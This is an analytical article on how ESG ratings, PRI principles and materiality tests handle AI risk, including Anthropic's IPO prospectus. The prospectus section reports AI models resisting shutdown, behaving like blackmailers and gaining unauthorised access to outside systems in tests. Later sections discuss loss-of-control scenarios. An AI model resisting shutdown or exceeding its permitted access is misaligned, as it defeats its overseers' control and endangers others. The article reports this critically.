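# Criticism of ESG and responsible investment as a response to AI risk

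## How responsible investors approach AI

ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, three groups of factors that investors use to judge a company alongside its financial accounts. Carbon emissions are an environmental factor, the treatment of workers is a social one, and the independence of the board is a governance one. Responsible investment means taking such factors into account when choosing what to hold and when acting as an owner. Pension funds, insurers, charities and the asset managers who invest for them do this, some for moral reasons and others because they expect that a company that poisons a river or cheats its staff will eventually cost its shareholders money.

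Responsible investors now approach artificial intelligence with methods they developed for climate change, labour rights and corporate governance. Critics say that investors who rely on these methods overlook the worst things AI could do and reward companies for paperwork. Defenders answer that good oversight of AI starts with questions investors have long asked companies, such as who on the board is accountable and how the company manages its risks.

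### The Principles for Responsible Investment

The main international body for responsible investment is the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a UN-supported network of investors. Two UN bodies, the UNEP Finance Initiative and the Global Compact, launched it in 2006. According to the UN Global Compact's *Integrate the Principles for Responsible Investment*, investors devised the principles themselves because they believed ESG issues can affect portfolio performance. If that is right, investors who ignore ESG may be breaching their fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act in the interest of the people whose money they manage.

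An organisation that signs makes six voluntary commitments:

1. to bring ESG issues into its investment analysis and decisions;
2. to be an active owner and bring ESG issues into its ownership policies;
3. to seek proper disclosure on ESG issues from the companies it invests in;
4. to promote the principles within the investment industry;
5. to work with other signatories on putting them into effect;
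6. to report on its own activities and progress.

More than 5,000 organisations have signed the principles, according to the OECD's *Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI)*. The latest exact count available is from 30 June 2024, when the PRI had 5,315 signatories with US$128.4 trillion in assets. Later that year its chief executive, David Atkin (2024), said that 750 of them, or about one in seven, were asset owners, meaning pension funds and similar bodies that own the money they invest. Most of the other signatories manage money for somebody else.

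The PRI requires investor signatories to have a responsible investment policy covering more than half of their assets, senior oversight of that policy, and at least one person whose role includes carrying it out. That person may be an outside contractor and may have other duties, and the policy need not be public. These requirements concern how the investor organises itself, and an investor could meet all of them without having written anything about AI. The PRI also has no regulatory powers, so it cannot order a fund to sell a share or vote against a director.

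The PRI enforces its minimum requirements gently. Between 2018 and September 2024 it approached 389 signatories that fell short of them, and 87% of those then met them. It expelled seven, which managed less than $17 billion in total according to the PRI's table, compared with $128 trillion for all signatories. The PRI attributes the low number of expulsions to its policy of helping signatories improve over two years before it removes them, and the 87% figure gives some support to this explanation. But the requirements are also low if nearly every signatory can meet them with a little help. The PRI can also remove signatories for failing to report or pay their fee.

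Signatories supply the data themselves. The PRI says outsiders can catch exaggerations because signatories' responses on the minimum requirements are public, but this check is incomplete. In the 2025 cycle, signatories that had already reported publicly and met the minimum could skip the modules containing those questions. According to *The 2026 PRI Reporting Window Closes 29 July* (Daskam Smith and Riedl, 2026), a guide for private capital firms, in 2026 the PRI stopped publishing what signatories report about the size and breakdown of their assets.

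### From a worry to a vote

A pension fund that is uneasy about the AI of a technology company it holds shares in must first decide whether the risk is material, meaning important enough to act on. Under single (financial) materiality, a risk matters if it could change the company's own value. Double materiality also counts harm the company could do to people or the environment, whether or not that harm affects the company's value. Financial arguments underpinned 67% of PRI signatories' rationales for acting on sustainability outcomes, according to Sustainable Investor's *PRI Signatories Link Responsible Investment to Fiduciary Duty*, which draws on reports from 4,327 signatories.

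Few funds can study thousands of companies themselves, so most buy outside research. Private firms such as MSCI and Sustainalytics sell ESG ratings, which grade how well a company handles ESG risks. These raters, like funds' own analysts, depend heavily on what companies choose to publish.

Responsible investors ask companies for disclosure, but little is available on AI. The asset manager Amundi observes that many companies now have ethical AI principles but disclose little about practical controls. Even companies that publish a lot are hard to compare. Caira, Fitzjohn-Sykes, Fehlinger and colleagues (2026), in *Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI. Are they ready?*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, point out that investors have no common disclosure framework and no comparable indicators for judging whether a company's AI is trustworthy. Meanwhile, investors have begun to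 write their own expectations. The British manager RLAM, for example, separates the duties of companies that build AI from those of companies that only use it.

If the answers disappoint, the fund can vote or sell. Voting is part of stewardship, the use of ownership to influence a company, which also includes letters and private meetings. Shareholders can propose a request for a vote at the annual meeting, and in the United States, securities Rule 14a-8 requires the company to include qualifying requests on the ballot it sends out. These votes are usually not binding. ESG Investor's *Governance Concerns Outstripped by AI Ambition* reports that a 2024 proposal asking Apple for more transparency about AI won 37.5% of the votes cast. The proposal failed, but that is enough support for a board to notice.

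Each of these steps depends on the one before. If a fund decides that a risk is not material, it has no reason to look for a rating that covers it, ask the company about it or vote on it.

### What the PRI tells investors about AI

The PRI's fullest statement on the subject is a 2026 article on its blog by Thomas Abrams, its head of human rights, social and governance issues. Posts on the blog do not necessarily represent the organisation's view, but Abrams runs the relevant programme, and the article describes what the PRI is doing about AI as well as what he thinks investors should do.

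Abrams sorts AI risks under four themes that the PRI already works on. For human rights, his example is a US lawsuit in which job applicants over 40 allege that screening tools made by the software company Workday disadvantaged them. For climate, he cites Google's disclosures, which suggest that its emissions are about 51% above their 2019 level, with AI's energy demand a primary contributor. For nature, he cites Bloomberg's finding that around two thirds of the data centres built or in development since 2022 are in regions short of water. For governance, he cites an analysis by ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on voting, which found that only about 8% of more than 3,000 US-listed companies disclosed any board oversight of AI.

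He then recommends eight early steps for investors. They should find out which AI systems a company uses, which board member is responsible for them, how the company identifies and escalates AI risks, and whether it is ready for new regulation. They should review its human rights checks and its use of energy and water. They should also press it to be open about its AI uses and safeguards, and look at what it requires of its technology suppliers.

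Abrams names cybersecurity and misinformation among the risks, but not catastrophic risk or loss of control. An investor could ask about either of the latter under risk management or safeguards, but nothing in the eight steps prompts them to. The steps are also better suited to a bank or retailer that buys AI than to a company that builds it. None of them covers what a new model can do, or under what conditions its developer would hold it back.

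Abrams is writing for investors who are unsure where to begin, so some omissions are to be expected. He says "new principles may well be needed" as the technology matures, but holds that the foundations for responsible engagement already exist. For more detail, he refers readers to guides from other bodies, including the OECD's 2026 due diligence guidance for responsible AI, and says the PRI would rather draw on existing expertise than duplicate it. The PRI's working group on AI will inform its next steps.

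The PRI's events since then have taken a similar approach. In June 2026 it held a webinar on managing AI governance risks across a portfolio, with a focus on companies outside the technology sector. The agenda for its annual conference in Amsterdam that October included a debate on the motion that AI demands "a climate-style investor response" and a session on workers and AI. Ben Caldecott, who works on sustainable finance at Oxford, attended the conference. In *What do investors believe about AI?* (2026), he reports hearing many calls for AI policies and closer oversight, but very little about what the policies should say or what companies should be accountable for. That month, investors with more than $11 trillion in assets also issued a joint statement setting out expectations on board oversight, published policies, evidence of implementation and impact assessments. Caldecott thought the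 statement important but says it took no position on the questions that divide investors.

### Catastrophic risk, loss of control and the listing of Anthropic

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or the breakdown of society. Loss of control means AI systems acting against their operators' wishes in ways the operators cannot stop or reverse. A catastrophe could happen without loss of control if a terrorist used an obedient model to help make a weapon, and a system that its operators cannot control might do only minor damage. People who worry about frontier labs, the companies developing the most capable models, tend to fear the two in combination.

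Some responsible investors take the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously. Caldecott and his colleagues have written fifteen questions on which reasonable investors might disagree, including whether to slow progress at the frontier and whether developers should submit to independent audit. From the patterns of answers they see in the debate, they identified seven types of investor. One of these, "safety first", puts catastrophe and loss of control ahead of every other concern. But most of the industry seems to be focused on other risks. Investment Week's *Two thirds of investors flag AI boom as biggest ESG risk* (2026) reports that two thirds of the institutional investors and intermediaries surveyed by the fund manager Capital Group picked the environmental consequences of the AI boom as the most significant ESG risk in the near future.

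In 2026, the Pentagon asked Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, to remove guardrails that prevent its models from selecting targets autonomously. Anthropic resisted, as Ellmen (2026) recounts in *The AI backlash is hitting sustainable investors*. The dispute shows how a company can face the question of control even when nobody has lost control of an AI system. Anthropic had to decide, under pressure from a powerful customer, whether to keep a safeguard on a lethal use of its product, and its owners have good reason to ask who makes such decisions and on what grounds.

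Until recently most responsible investors could not put that question to Anthropic as shareholders. Ellmen writes that ESG funds had built up large holdings in technology companies since the early 2000s because their managers assumed the sector posed no major ESG obstacles. But the leading independent labs were private, and most sustainable investors buy only listed shares. Three American philanthropic funders were among the exceptions. In 2024 the Ford Foundation, Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation bought a small stake in Anthropic for $7.5 million.

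Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold them at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The listing let ordinary ESG funds buy shares in a frontier lab with an unusual legal form, a public benefit corporation, which must balance financial interests against social ones. Other frontier developers were already on the stock market. SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI, had listed in June, and shareholders in Alphabet or Meta already owned part of those companies' AI laboratories. Many funds had little choice about their exposure to AI. Caldecott calculates that seven companies closely tied to AI, including Nvidia and Microsoft, made up about a fifth of the MSCI World index even before Anthropic's debut.

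### Who the critics are

The criticisms of this approach come from scattered sources: academics, campaigners, investors themselves and US politicians. They do not form a school.

Academics and campaigners object that a test based on a company's own value can miss a disaster that harms everyone else. Caldecott complains that investors demand AI policies without saying what the policies should contain. Amundi, an investor, criticises companies for publishing principles but leaving out the controls. Charles Radclyffe of the ESG data company EthicsGrade told ESG Investor that generative AI had made investors less concerned about the risks and more enthusiastic about the opportunities. Campaigners who file shareholder proposals complain that a board can ignore the vote. Republican politicians in the United States, by contrast, accuse fund managers of using other people's savings to pursue political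 aims.

Some of these critics want investors to press AI companies much harder, while the Republican campaign wants them to stop pressing companies on such matters at all. Few of them mention the PRI by name. Steven Okun and two colleagues at the consultancy APAC Advisors do so in Eco-Business' *Responsible investment's AI trilemma*, arguing that the PRI's signatories have yet to extend their responsibility fully to AI, and that investors who ignore its harms cannot credibly call themselves responsible. The harms they mean are emissions, job losses and inequality. Anyone who accuses the PRI of neglecting catastrophic risk is therefore mostly applying to it an argument that others have made against ESG in general.

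## Which AI risks count as material

A harm caused by an AI model can be material under double materiality but not under single materiality. If the model leaks customers' data, its developer may face lawsuits and lose contracts, so the risk is material under both tests. If the model puts thousands of junior staff at other firms out of work, the developer loses no money unless a government taxes it or its customers object, so an investor who applies single materiality can leave the harm out. Under double materiality, the lost jobs count whether or not the developer loses money.

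Phenomenal World, a political economy publication, traces the narrower test to Michael Jensen, who argued in the early 2000s that companies could serve their stakeholders and still maximise shareholder value. An older definition of a stakeholder included anyone who can affect a company or is affected by it, but Jensen counted only those who can substantially affect the company's welfare. His definition excludes people whom the company harms but who cannot sue it, boycott it or vote for a government that will regulate it. The EU brought double materiality into its sustainable finance rules, but the IFRS Foundation, which oversees the main international accounting standards, wrote its sustainability standards to meet investors' needs.

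An example with a hypothetical probability and damages shows how much the narrower test can leave out. Suppose a lab is worth $1.5 trillion, Anthropic's valuation on its debut according to *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026), and has a 0.1% chance each year of causing an accident that costs society $50 trillion. The expected cost to society is $50 billion a year. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose only what their shares are worth. Their expected loss is 0.1% of $1.5 trillion, or $1.5 billion a year, which is 3% of the cost to society. Almost all the rest falls on the victims and on the governments that help them, because a bankrupt company cannot compensate anyone for a loss on that scale.

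If the lab halved the chance of the accident by spending an extra $5 billion a year on safety, society would avoid $25 billion a year in expected losses. Shareholders would pay the $5 billion but avoid only $750 million in expected losses, so an investor who considers only the value of the lab would have good reason to oppose the spending.

Single materiality still counts an accident that could destroy an AI lab, since few risks are more material to a shareholder than the loss of the whole company. But once an accident is bad enough to bankrupt the lab, its shareholders have no financial reason to care whether it costs everybody else $2 trillion or $50 trillion.

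### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that sells shares to the American public must first tell investors what could go wrong, in a section on risk factors. This section takes up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's October 2026 filing, and 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic's section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). In its section, Anthropic acknowledges that AI models, including its own, have shown behaviour resembling blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down. It also discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, though it found no evidence that they were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

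Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at the Fletcher School at Tufts University, thinks the candour of Anthropic's IPO filing serves the wrong audience. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) finds that the filing covers catastrophic risk, job displacement, rogue agents and the concentration of industry power, but only as possible costs to Anthropic. It does not count the harm the company's products could do to everyone else. The filing even lists Anthropic's openness about danger as a legal risk, since its public statements "may be used against us in litigation".

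The wording of the filing mostly supports this. Anthropic warns that its models could develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place, and that the resulting safety incidents, regulatory intervention and reputational harm "could adversely affect our business". The company also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says that AI could concentrate wealth and power in ways that harm society, as quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. So Chakravorti overstates his point slightly if he means that outsiders appear only as a source of costs. But none of the passages that journalists have quoted indicates how large the harm to outsiders could be.

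Nolan also quotes Anthropic's warning that the harm from a catastrophic incident might be too large for any single insurer, and potentially for the whole insurance industry, to cover. Shareholders are being warned of an uninsured loss, but victims may have nobody to compensate them, because the damage could exceed both the insurance and the company's own assets.

Anthropic can fairly answer that a prospectus exists to inform potential investors. Chakravorti accepts this and proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", for everyone else. He bases his case on Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation. Anthropic states on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that, besides its stockholders' financial interests, it must weigh "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct" and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI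 for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law already requires such a company to report periodically on how it has served the people it affects. Chakravorti thinks Anthropic's reports so far describe effort rather than results.

He would decide what the new statement should contain by comparing the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled in a research collaboration with Oxfam. His examples of what Anthropic left out include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills declined through reliance on an algorithm, and a Kenyan worker who labelled toxic content. He notes that Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once in the prospectus and never mentions the loss of workers' skills. A Public Risk Statement would require the company to say who checks the AI and whether those people have the time, records and authority to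 overrule it.

These are good questions, but the examples don't support the case against Anthropic well. The Dutch scandal came to light before the company was selling a product, and the Kenyan worker's job was connected with OpenAI's ChatGPT. The examples are also all harms of an ordinary scale. A Public Risk Statement would do more about catastrophic risk if the company also had to say how large an accident it considers possible and who would pay for the part insurers cannot cover.

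Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objects in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most problems of controlling its models as prosaic, and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. If he is right, the filing is inadequate even as a warning to shareholders, who would lose everything in the worst cases.

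### The universal owner

The main reply in defense of financial materiality is that many large investors, such as pension funds and index funds, own shares in nearly the whole market. The management scholars James Hawley and Andrew Williams call them universal owners. When one company in the portfolio harms the others, a universal owner loses money on its other shares, so it has a financial reason to restrain the company doing the harm. Hiro Mizuno took this view as chief investment officer of Japan's Government Pension Investment Fund, and said the fund's responsibility was to make markets more sustainable instead of trying to beat them.

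Suppose the accident in this example destroys the lab and $20 trillion of the value of other listed companies. An investor that owns 1% of every listed company then has an expected loss of $15 million a year on its shares in the lab and $200 million a year on the rest of its portfolio, more than thirteen times as much.

| Who bears the loss | Loss if the accident happens | Expected loss per year |
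|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $50 trillion | $50 billion |
| All the lab's shareholders | $1.5 trillion | $1.5 billion |
| Owner of 1% of the lab only | $15 billion | $15 million |
| Owner of 1% of every listed company | $215 billion | $215 million |

This improves on the view of a shareholder who owns only the lab. Together, the owners of the whole market would bear $21.5 trillion of the accident's $50 trillion cost, or 43%, compared with the 3% borne by the lab's shareholders. A universal owner who understood this might well support safety spending that the lab's other shareholders would reject.

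The remaining 57% still falls outside the stock market, on people's lives and health, their homes, private businesses and public services. An investor that counts only the effects on its portfolio leaves all of this out.

A universal owner also gains when AI develops quickly. It owns the seven AI-heavy companies that Caldecott counted, and many others that hope to profit from using AI. Suppose, again only for illustration, that all the other listed companies are worth $100 trillion, so our investor's 1% is worth about $1 trillion. If a faster race between labs raised the value of that portfolio by 0.03% a year, the investor would gain about $300 million, more than its expected loss of $215 million from the accident. Society would gain from faster progress too, and might judge the risk worth taking, but the investor would reach that conclusion while leaving out more than half of the damage.

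Extinction is the hardest case for the universal-owner argument because an investor can lose no more than its portfolio. The universal owner in the example would lose about $1 trillion whether the stock market collapsed permanently or everybody died. That is much more than the lab's shareholders could lose, but it doesn't include the value of the lives lost, and no investor would survive to benefit from having been careful. To give human survival its proper weight, a pension fund has to care about its members' lives as well as their savings, which goes beyond financial materiality.

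### Present harms and loss of control

Even investors who agree to count harm to outsiders disagree about which harms should come first. Some ESG fund managers worried about rogue AI early on. *ESG fund managers who bet big on tech are worried about blowback* (Naik and Kishan, 2023) reported that Fidelity International was among the managers talking to companies that develop self-learning AI for fighter jets about safety features such as a "kill switch", in case AI systems went rogue "in a dramatic way". But Marcel Stotzel, the Fidelity portfolio manager who described the talks, presented AI as a short-term risk to investors and feared that one unexpected incident could cause a serious fall in the market, so his interest in a kill switch was compatible with single materiality.

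Other investors in the same report were more worried about discrimination, misuse of personal data, election disinformation and layoffs. These concerns are closer to the usual agenda, which includes the PRI's four themes.

Stéphane Chatonsky, a company director who invests in and advises Australian AI companies, considers this order of priorities a moral failure. *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* (Chatonsky, 2026) compares loss of control with climate change. The world has responded to climate change with an international scientific panel, the Paris Agreement and hundreds of billions of dollars in spending, and Australian listed companies must publish climate-related financial disclosures. For loss of control, Chatonsky finds a few underfunded safety institutes, some voluntary commitments and a small community of researchers. Chatonsky accepts that the probability is more uncertain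 than for climate change and that experts dispute how loss of control would happen, but argues for acting anyway because the worst outcome would be harder to reverse and might arrive sooner.

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates the effects of automated systems, takes nearly the opposite view. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, argue that talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning hypothetical systems with general cognitive abilities, distracts from holding companies accountable for harm they are doing now. They make three main objections:

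- People who treat AGI as inevitable stop asking whether society wants it, and turn a political choice into an engineering problem.
- The probabilities are experts' personal judgements about something unprecedented, yet researchers put them into formulas as if they were observed frequencies.
- Once someone multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by a near-infinite number of future people, no injustice in the present can compete.

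The objection about probabilities applies to the example above, because nobody has observed enough AI catastrophes to say whether 0.1% is too high or too low. The objection about future people has less force, because the $50 trillion figure included none of them and the expected cost was still enormous. Poor numbers are a problem for both sides of the dispute, since present-day risks are hard to quantify too. Crystal Geng, an ESG analyst at BNP Paribas Asset Management, told Naik and Kishan that her firm lacked the tools to quantify AI risk. When it asked companies how many jobs they might cut because of AI, none that she had seen could give a useful figure.

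Müller and Spielkamp also argue that companies find it convenient to talk about superintelligence because it does not threaten investors' returns. Either AI stays under control and profits are safe, or it does not and profits are irrelevant because everybody is dead. Extinction is a problem for the universal owner for much the same reason, but Müller and Spielkamp use the point to argue for less attention to the risk. They leave out the cases in between, in which an AI system escapes its operators' control and causes an accident large enough to ruin its developer without killing everyone, as in the example. Anthropic itself warns its shareholders about safety incidents well short of extinction.

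They have a better case against philanthropy and policy than against investment. They point out that Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. But most responsible investors are still thinking about energy use, jobs and board oversight, as the first section described, so a few questions about loss of control would hardly crowd out those topics.

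Investors do not always have to choose between present accountability and long-term safety. Müller and Spielkamp accept that work on the two could in theory inform each other, though they think this fails when longtermists rank extinction risk above everything else. An investor who asks a company who can overrule its AI, who can switch it off and whether it reports incidents will learn something about both. The choice becomes harder when time is short or the two concerns conflict, such as over whether a company should spend its next safety budget on reducing bias or on containing its most capable models.

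### Attempts at a broader test

Thomas Vergunst of the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership wants investors to keep materiality but apply it more broadly. In *AI and sustainable finance*, Vergunst (2026) argues that social and environmental harms are "not 'non-financial' for very long". Data centres are one example of how harm to neighbours becomes a financial cost to the company. The International Energy Agency projects that their electricity use will more than double to about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, and Vergunst says that AI is already raising electricity prices in the United States and that data centres are provoking local opposition and political intervention. Vergunst wants investors to ask about effects on workers, dependence on outside suppliers, energy and water, and whether companies can explain their systems' decisions.

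The article also promotes a course that Vergunst developed, but its argument is convincing for harms that build gradually. Regulators, courts and customers have time to react, and an investor who sees the reaction coming can act early. The argument does not work for a sudden catastrophe, because the company may no longer exist when the costs come due. Vergunst's ethical argument is stronger for that case. Investors help create the world their clients will retire into, and those clients will care about more than the size of their pensions. Vergunst says that AI poses an existential threat to democracies and totalitarian states alike, but the list of questions for companies does not include loss of control.

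*Silicon Boundaries*, a joint project of the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group and Theia Finance Labs, tries to set out what AI could damage. It defines boundaries as thresholds beyond which AI's contribution to social instability outweighs its benefits. The first version has 45 boundaries in nine categories, ranging from physical and mental health to financial stability. Together they mark out a "safe operating space", a term the group borrowed from the planetary boundaries of environmental science. Society can enlarge this space with better regulation or training and shrink it by removing safeguards.

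The group also gives investors a financial reason to take part. If society restrains AI to stay within the boundaries, data centres and technology companies could lose much of their value, a risk the group calls the Silicon Bubble. Its four scenarios combine high or low losses for investors with high or low harm to society. In "Gilded Cage", for instance, AI spreads and does serious harm while the investments keep their value. The framework thus shows that an investor using only single materiality could be quite content with a harmful outcome.

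Several boundaries concern AI agents beyond human oversight. In their launch report, when the list had more than thirty boundaries, Thomä and Caldecott placed them in four categories:

- **Information integrity** covers agents that pose as humans on a large scale.
- **Political stability** covers "loss of human control" over AI tools that can run information operations or manipulate markets.
- **Safety and security** covers agents that spread beyond the capacity of human institutions to monitor, govern or contain them.
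- **Rights and dignity** covers systems that nobody can recall, such as agents running on a blockchain with no single point at which to switch them off.

An investor could ask a lab whether it can still shut down every copy of an agent after customers have deployed it. That question is much more specific than whether the company has an AI policy.

Thomä and Caldecott applied the framework to Anthropic shortly before its stock market listing. In *What does Anthropic mean for the safe operating space for AI?*, Caldecott (2026) explains that they found the company's business directly touches 20 of the 45 boundaries. Its record may ease pressure on 4 of these, may add pressure on 8 and is mixed on the other 8. They credit Anthropic with safeguards against its models helping with biological and chemical weapons, and with letting two outside evaluators, METR and SecureBio, publish findings without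 its approval, although it can require redactions. They also credit it with calling for industry-wide limits on the pace of development, but note that it does not necessarily follow those limits itself.

The risks listed on the other side include the continuous release of new models, which rules and institutions may not keep up with, and agents that could displace workers faster than those workers can find new jobs. Anthropic has also committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing capacity ahead of its revenue, which gives it an incentive to fill that capacity. The company depends on suppliers that also invest in it or lend to it, so losses could spread through the financial system.

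The assessment covers harms to outsiders that a shareholder could ignore, and it considers catastrophic misuse alongside jobs and publishing. Its totals are less informative because each boundary counts once, whether crossing it would mean that publishers lose some readers or that society cannot contain a dangerous system. An investor therefore cannot judge Anthropic by comparing the 4 with the 8.

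The Oxford group is still defining workable thresholds. Climate investors can refer to 1.5°C of warming, but in the launch report Thomä and Caldecott put question marks in place of the equivalent limits for screen time, digital services and computing power. They expect the limits to differ between societies and to change as safeguards improve or weaken. For now an investor can use the boundaries to decide what to ask Anthropic, but not to tell when the company has crossed one.

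## How ESG ratings score AI companies

An ESG rating gives investors a single grade, which many sustainable funds use to decide which shares they can hold. MSCI's ratings cover more than 17,000 issuers, according to the sustainability news site Reccessary.

### How MSCI reaches a letter grade

MSCI rates a company in five steps:

1. It chooses "key issues" for the company's industry and gives each a weight.
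2. It scores the company from 0 to 10 on each issue, comparing its exposure to the risk with how well it manages that risk.
3. It takes the weighted average of these scores.
4. It adjusts the average against the company's industry peers, which produces a new score from 0 to 10.
5. It converts the new score into one of seven letter grades, from CCC at the bottom to AAA at the top.

The second step means that a company with high exposure needs stronger controls than a company with low exposure to earn the same score.

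MSCI bases the weights in the first step on how much the industry contributes to a harm compared with other industries and how soon the harm may materialise, according to its *ESG Industry Materiality Map*. Harm to outsiders therefore has some influence on which issues count. But MSCI (2026) designs the finished rating to measure only a company's resilience to financially material risks, an approach called single materiality. MSCI also gives more weight to harms it expects sooner, which counts against a danger whose timing nobody knows.

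MSCI updated its ESG ratings model in 2026. Its summary of the planned changes (MSCI, 2025) mentions supply chains, sustainability targets and a general revision of the issues for each industry, but no key issue for the safety of AI models. The dangers of an AI model could still count under an existing issue. According to *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026), the social part of a rating covers data privacy, product safety and the treatment of staff and customers. An analyst could treat a model that helps somebody build a weapon as an unsafe product, but the product safety score would then combine that danger with much more ordinary defects.

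MSCI said one of the planned changes would reduce the effect of "indirect and concluded controversies" on ratings, which could make AI accidents count for less. If a lab's AI agents broke into another company's systems and the lab then settled the matter, the incident would presumably lower the lab's rating less than before, even if its next model were more capable.

### When every competitor shares the danger

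Suppose a software company is rated on three key issues. It scores 5 on privacy (weighted 40%), 7 on governance (40%) and 6 on the treatment of staff (20%), so its weighted average is 6.

Suppose a company averages 6 and the averages in its industry range from 3 to 8. In simplified form, the peer adjustment converts the company's position in this range to a score out of 10: (6 − 3) ÷ (8 − 3) × 10 = 6. Judging by an example in MSCI's *ESG Ratings model update*, the threshold for AAA is 8.571, which implies seven bands of equal width. A score of 6 falls in the A band.

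Suppose AI becomes more dangerous and every company in the industry loses 2 points. The effect on the grade depends on whether MSCI has reset the range.

| Situation | Company's average | Industry range | Adjusted score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the danger | 6 | 3 to 8 | 6 | A |
| After, with the old range | 4 | 3 to 8 | 2 | B |
| After, with a new range | 4 | 1 to 6 | 6 | A |

Under the old range, the company drops three grades, from A to B. Once the range moves down with the industry, the company gets its A back, although it is no less dangerous than when it had a B. MSCI recalibrates its issues and weights every year, and says its scoring parameters can also change during the year. A danger shared across the industry might therefore lower grades for a while and then stop affecting them.

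If AI safety were a single issue with a weight of 20%, a company's score on it would have to fall from 10 to 0 to lower its weighted average by 2 points. Good scores for privacy or board independence can therefore mask serious danger, even before the average is adjusted against the company's peers.

However, the adjustment hides only the risks that peers share, so a lab that is clearly more reckless than its rivals would still lose points against them. The choice of peers also matters. If MSCI compared a frontier lab with makers of office software, the lab's grade would suffer because few of those companies would share its worst risks. MSCI also has a sensible reason for comparing companies within an industry, which is that many investors want to own some technology shares regardless, and a relative grade helps them choose the better-run company. They can deal with the danger of the whole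 industry separately, by holding less of it.

### The grades of five technology companies

Sustainalytics, part of the financial research firm Morningstar, instead adds up a company's risk across its material issues, so a higher score is worse. According to Sustainalytics' *Information Center for Issuers*, a score from 30 to 39.99 means a high risk that ESG factors will materially affect the value of the business, and 40 or more means a severe risk. This method also uses single materiality. But Sustainalytics scores all industries on the same scale, so a danger that every AI company shares can raise all their scores.

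In Morningstar's *Beware of the ESG risks in these 8 AI companies*, an analyst recommended that investors use these scores to understand the environmental, social and governance risks of AI. The scores below for Meta and Alphabet come from the Sustainalytics page *Meta Platforms, Inc*, Microsoft's from *Microsoft Corp* and Amazon's from a similar Sustainalytics page, all as of spring 2025. The Swiss bank UBS reported Nvidia's score in late 2024. Any of these scores may have changed since.

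| Company | Risk score (lower is better) | Category | Rank in its industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 13.2 | Low | Top 3% |
| Microsoft | 14.2 | Low | 59th of 1,111 |
| Alphabet | 24.9 | Medium | 699th of 956 |
| Amazon | 26.1 | Medium | 429th of 467 |
| Meta | 32.7 | High | 952nd of 956 |

Only Nvidia and Microsoft deserve technology companies' reputation for good ESG grades on these figures. Alphabet and Amazon were in the middle category and well down their industry rankings, and Meta was almost last. Nvidia also had MSCI's top grade, AAA, which made it one of the companies MSCI calls leaders. MSCI's *WAVE Total Return* (2026), a report on an investment fund, shows that only companies graded AAA or AA are leaders, while those graded A, BBB or BB count as average.

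None of these grades measures how dangerous a company's AI is. Sustainalytics described Microsoft's exposure to ESG risk as low while Microsoft was one of OpenAI's main backers and sold access to its models. That may be fair for a software company with steady corporate customers, but it gives an investor little idea of what could happen if an OpenAI model went badly wrong.

### Why Anthropic received a "high risk" label

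Sustainalytics rated Anthropic "high" risk. Lupu (2026), in *Sustainalytics*, gives three main grounds for the rating: the governance of the company's products, data privacy and cybersecurity, and business ethics. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic labeled ‘high risk’ as investors’ concerns rise pre-IPO*, reported the day before Anthropic's stock market debut that researchers and investors were raising concerns about the company.

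Lupu thinks business ethics may be the most important of these in the long term, mainly because of conflicts of interest. Anthropic has committed $819 billion to computing capacity, and Morningstar estimates that nearly $500 billion of this involves suppliers with AI ambitions of their own, such as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX. Some of Anthropic's competitors are also its investors and business partners.

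Under product governance, Lupu discusses harmful outputs, misuse and the consequences of increasingly autonomous systems, which comes fairly close to loss of control. She credits Anthropic with a board committee on safety and risk, an outside certificate for its AI management, and its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. She weighs these against growing regulatory scrutiny, including an investigation of Anthropic that the US Federal Trade Commission opened in September 2026.

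Lupu also finds a gap between Anthropic's risks and what it discloses about managing them. She considers its disclosures on safety, privacy and cybersecurity meaningful, but finds less information on conflicts of interest, intellectual property and compliance. Anthropic publishes no comprehensive ESG report. Caldecott and Thomä looked for the company's energy use, emissions and water consumption, and found no figures in its publications or its filing.

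This partly supports the complaint that raters reward paperwork. Anthropic could probably improve its rating by publishing an ESG report and a policy on conflicts of interest, without making any model safer. But Lupu also wants evidence that controls work, which a company can't easily provide by writing a policy. A supplier that is also a rival and a shareholder is a problem for the other shareholders, regardless of how dangerous AI is.

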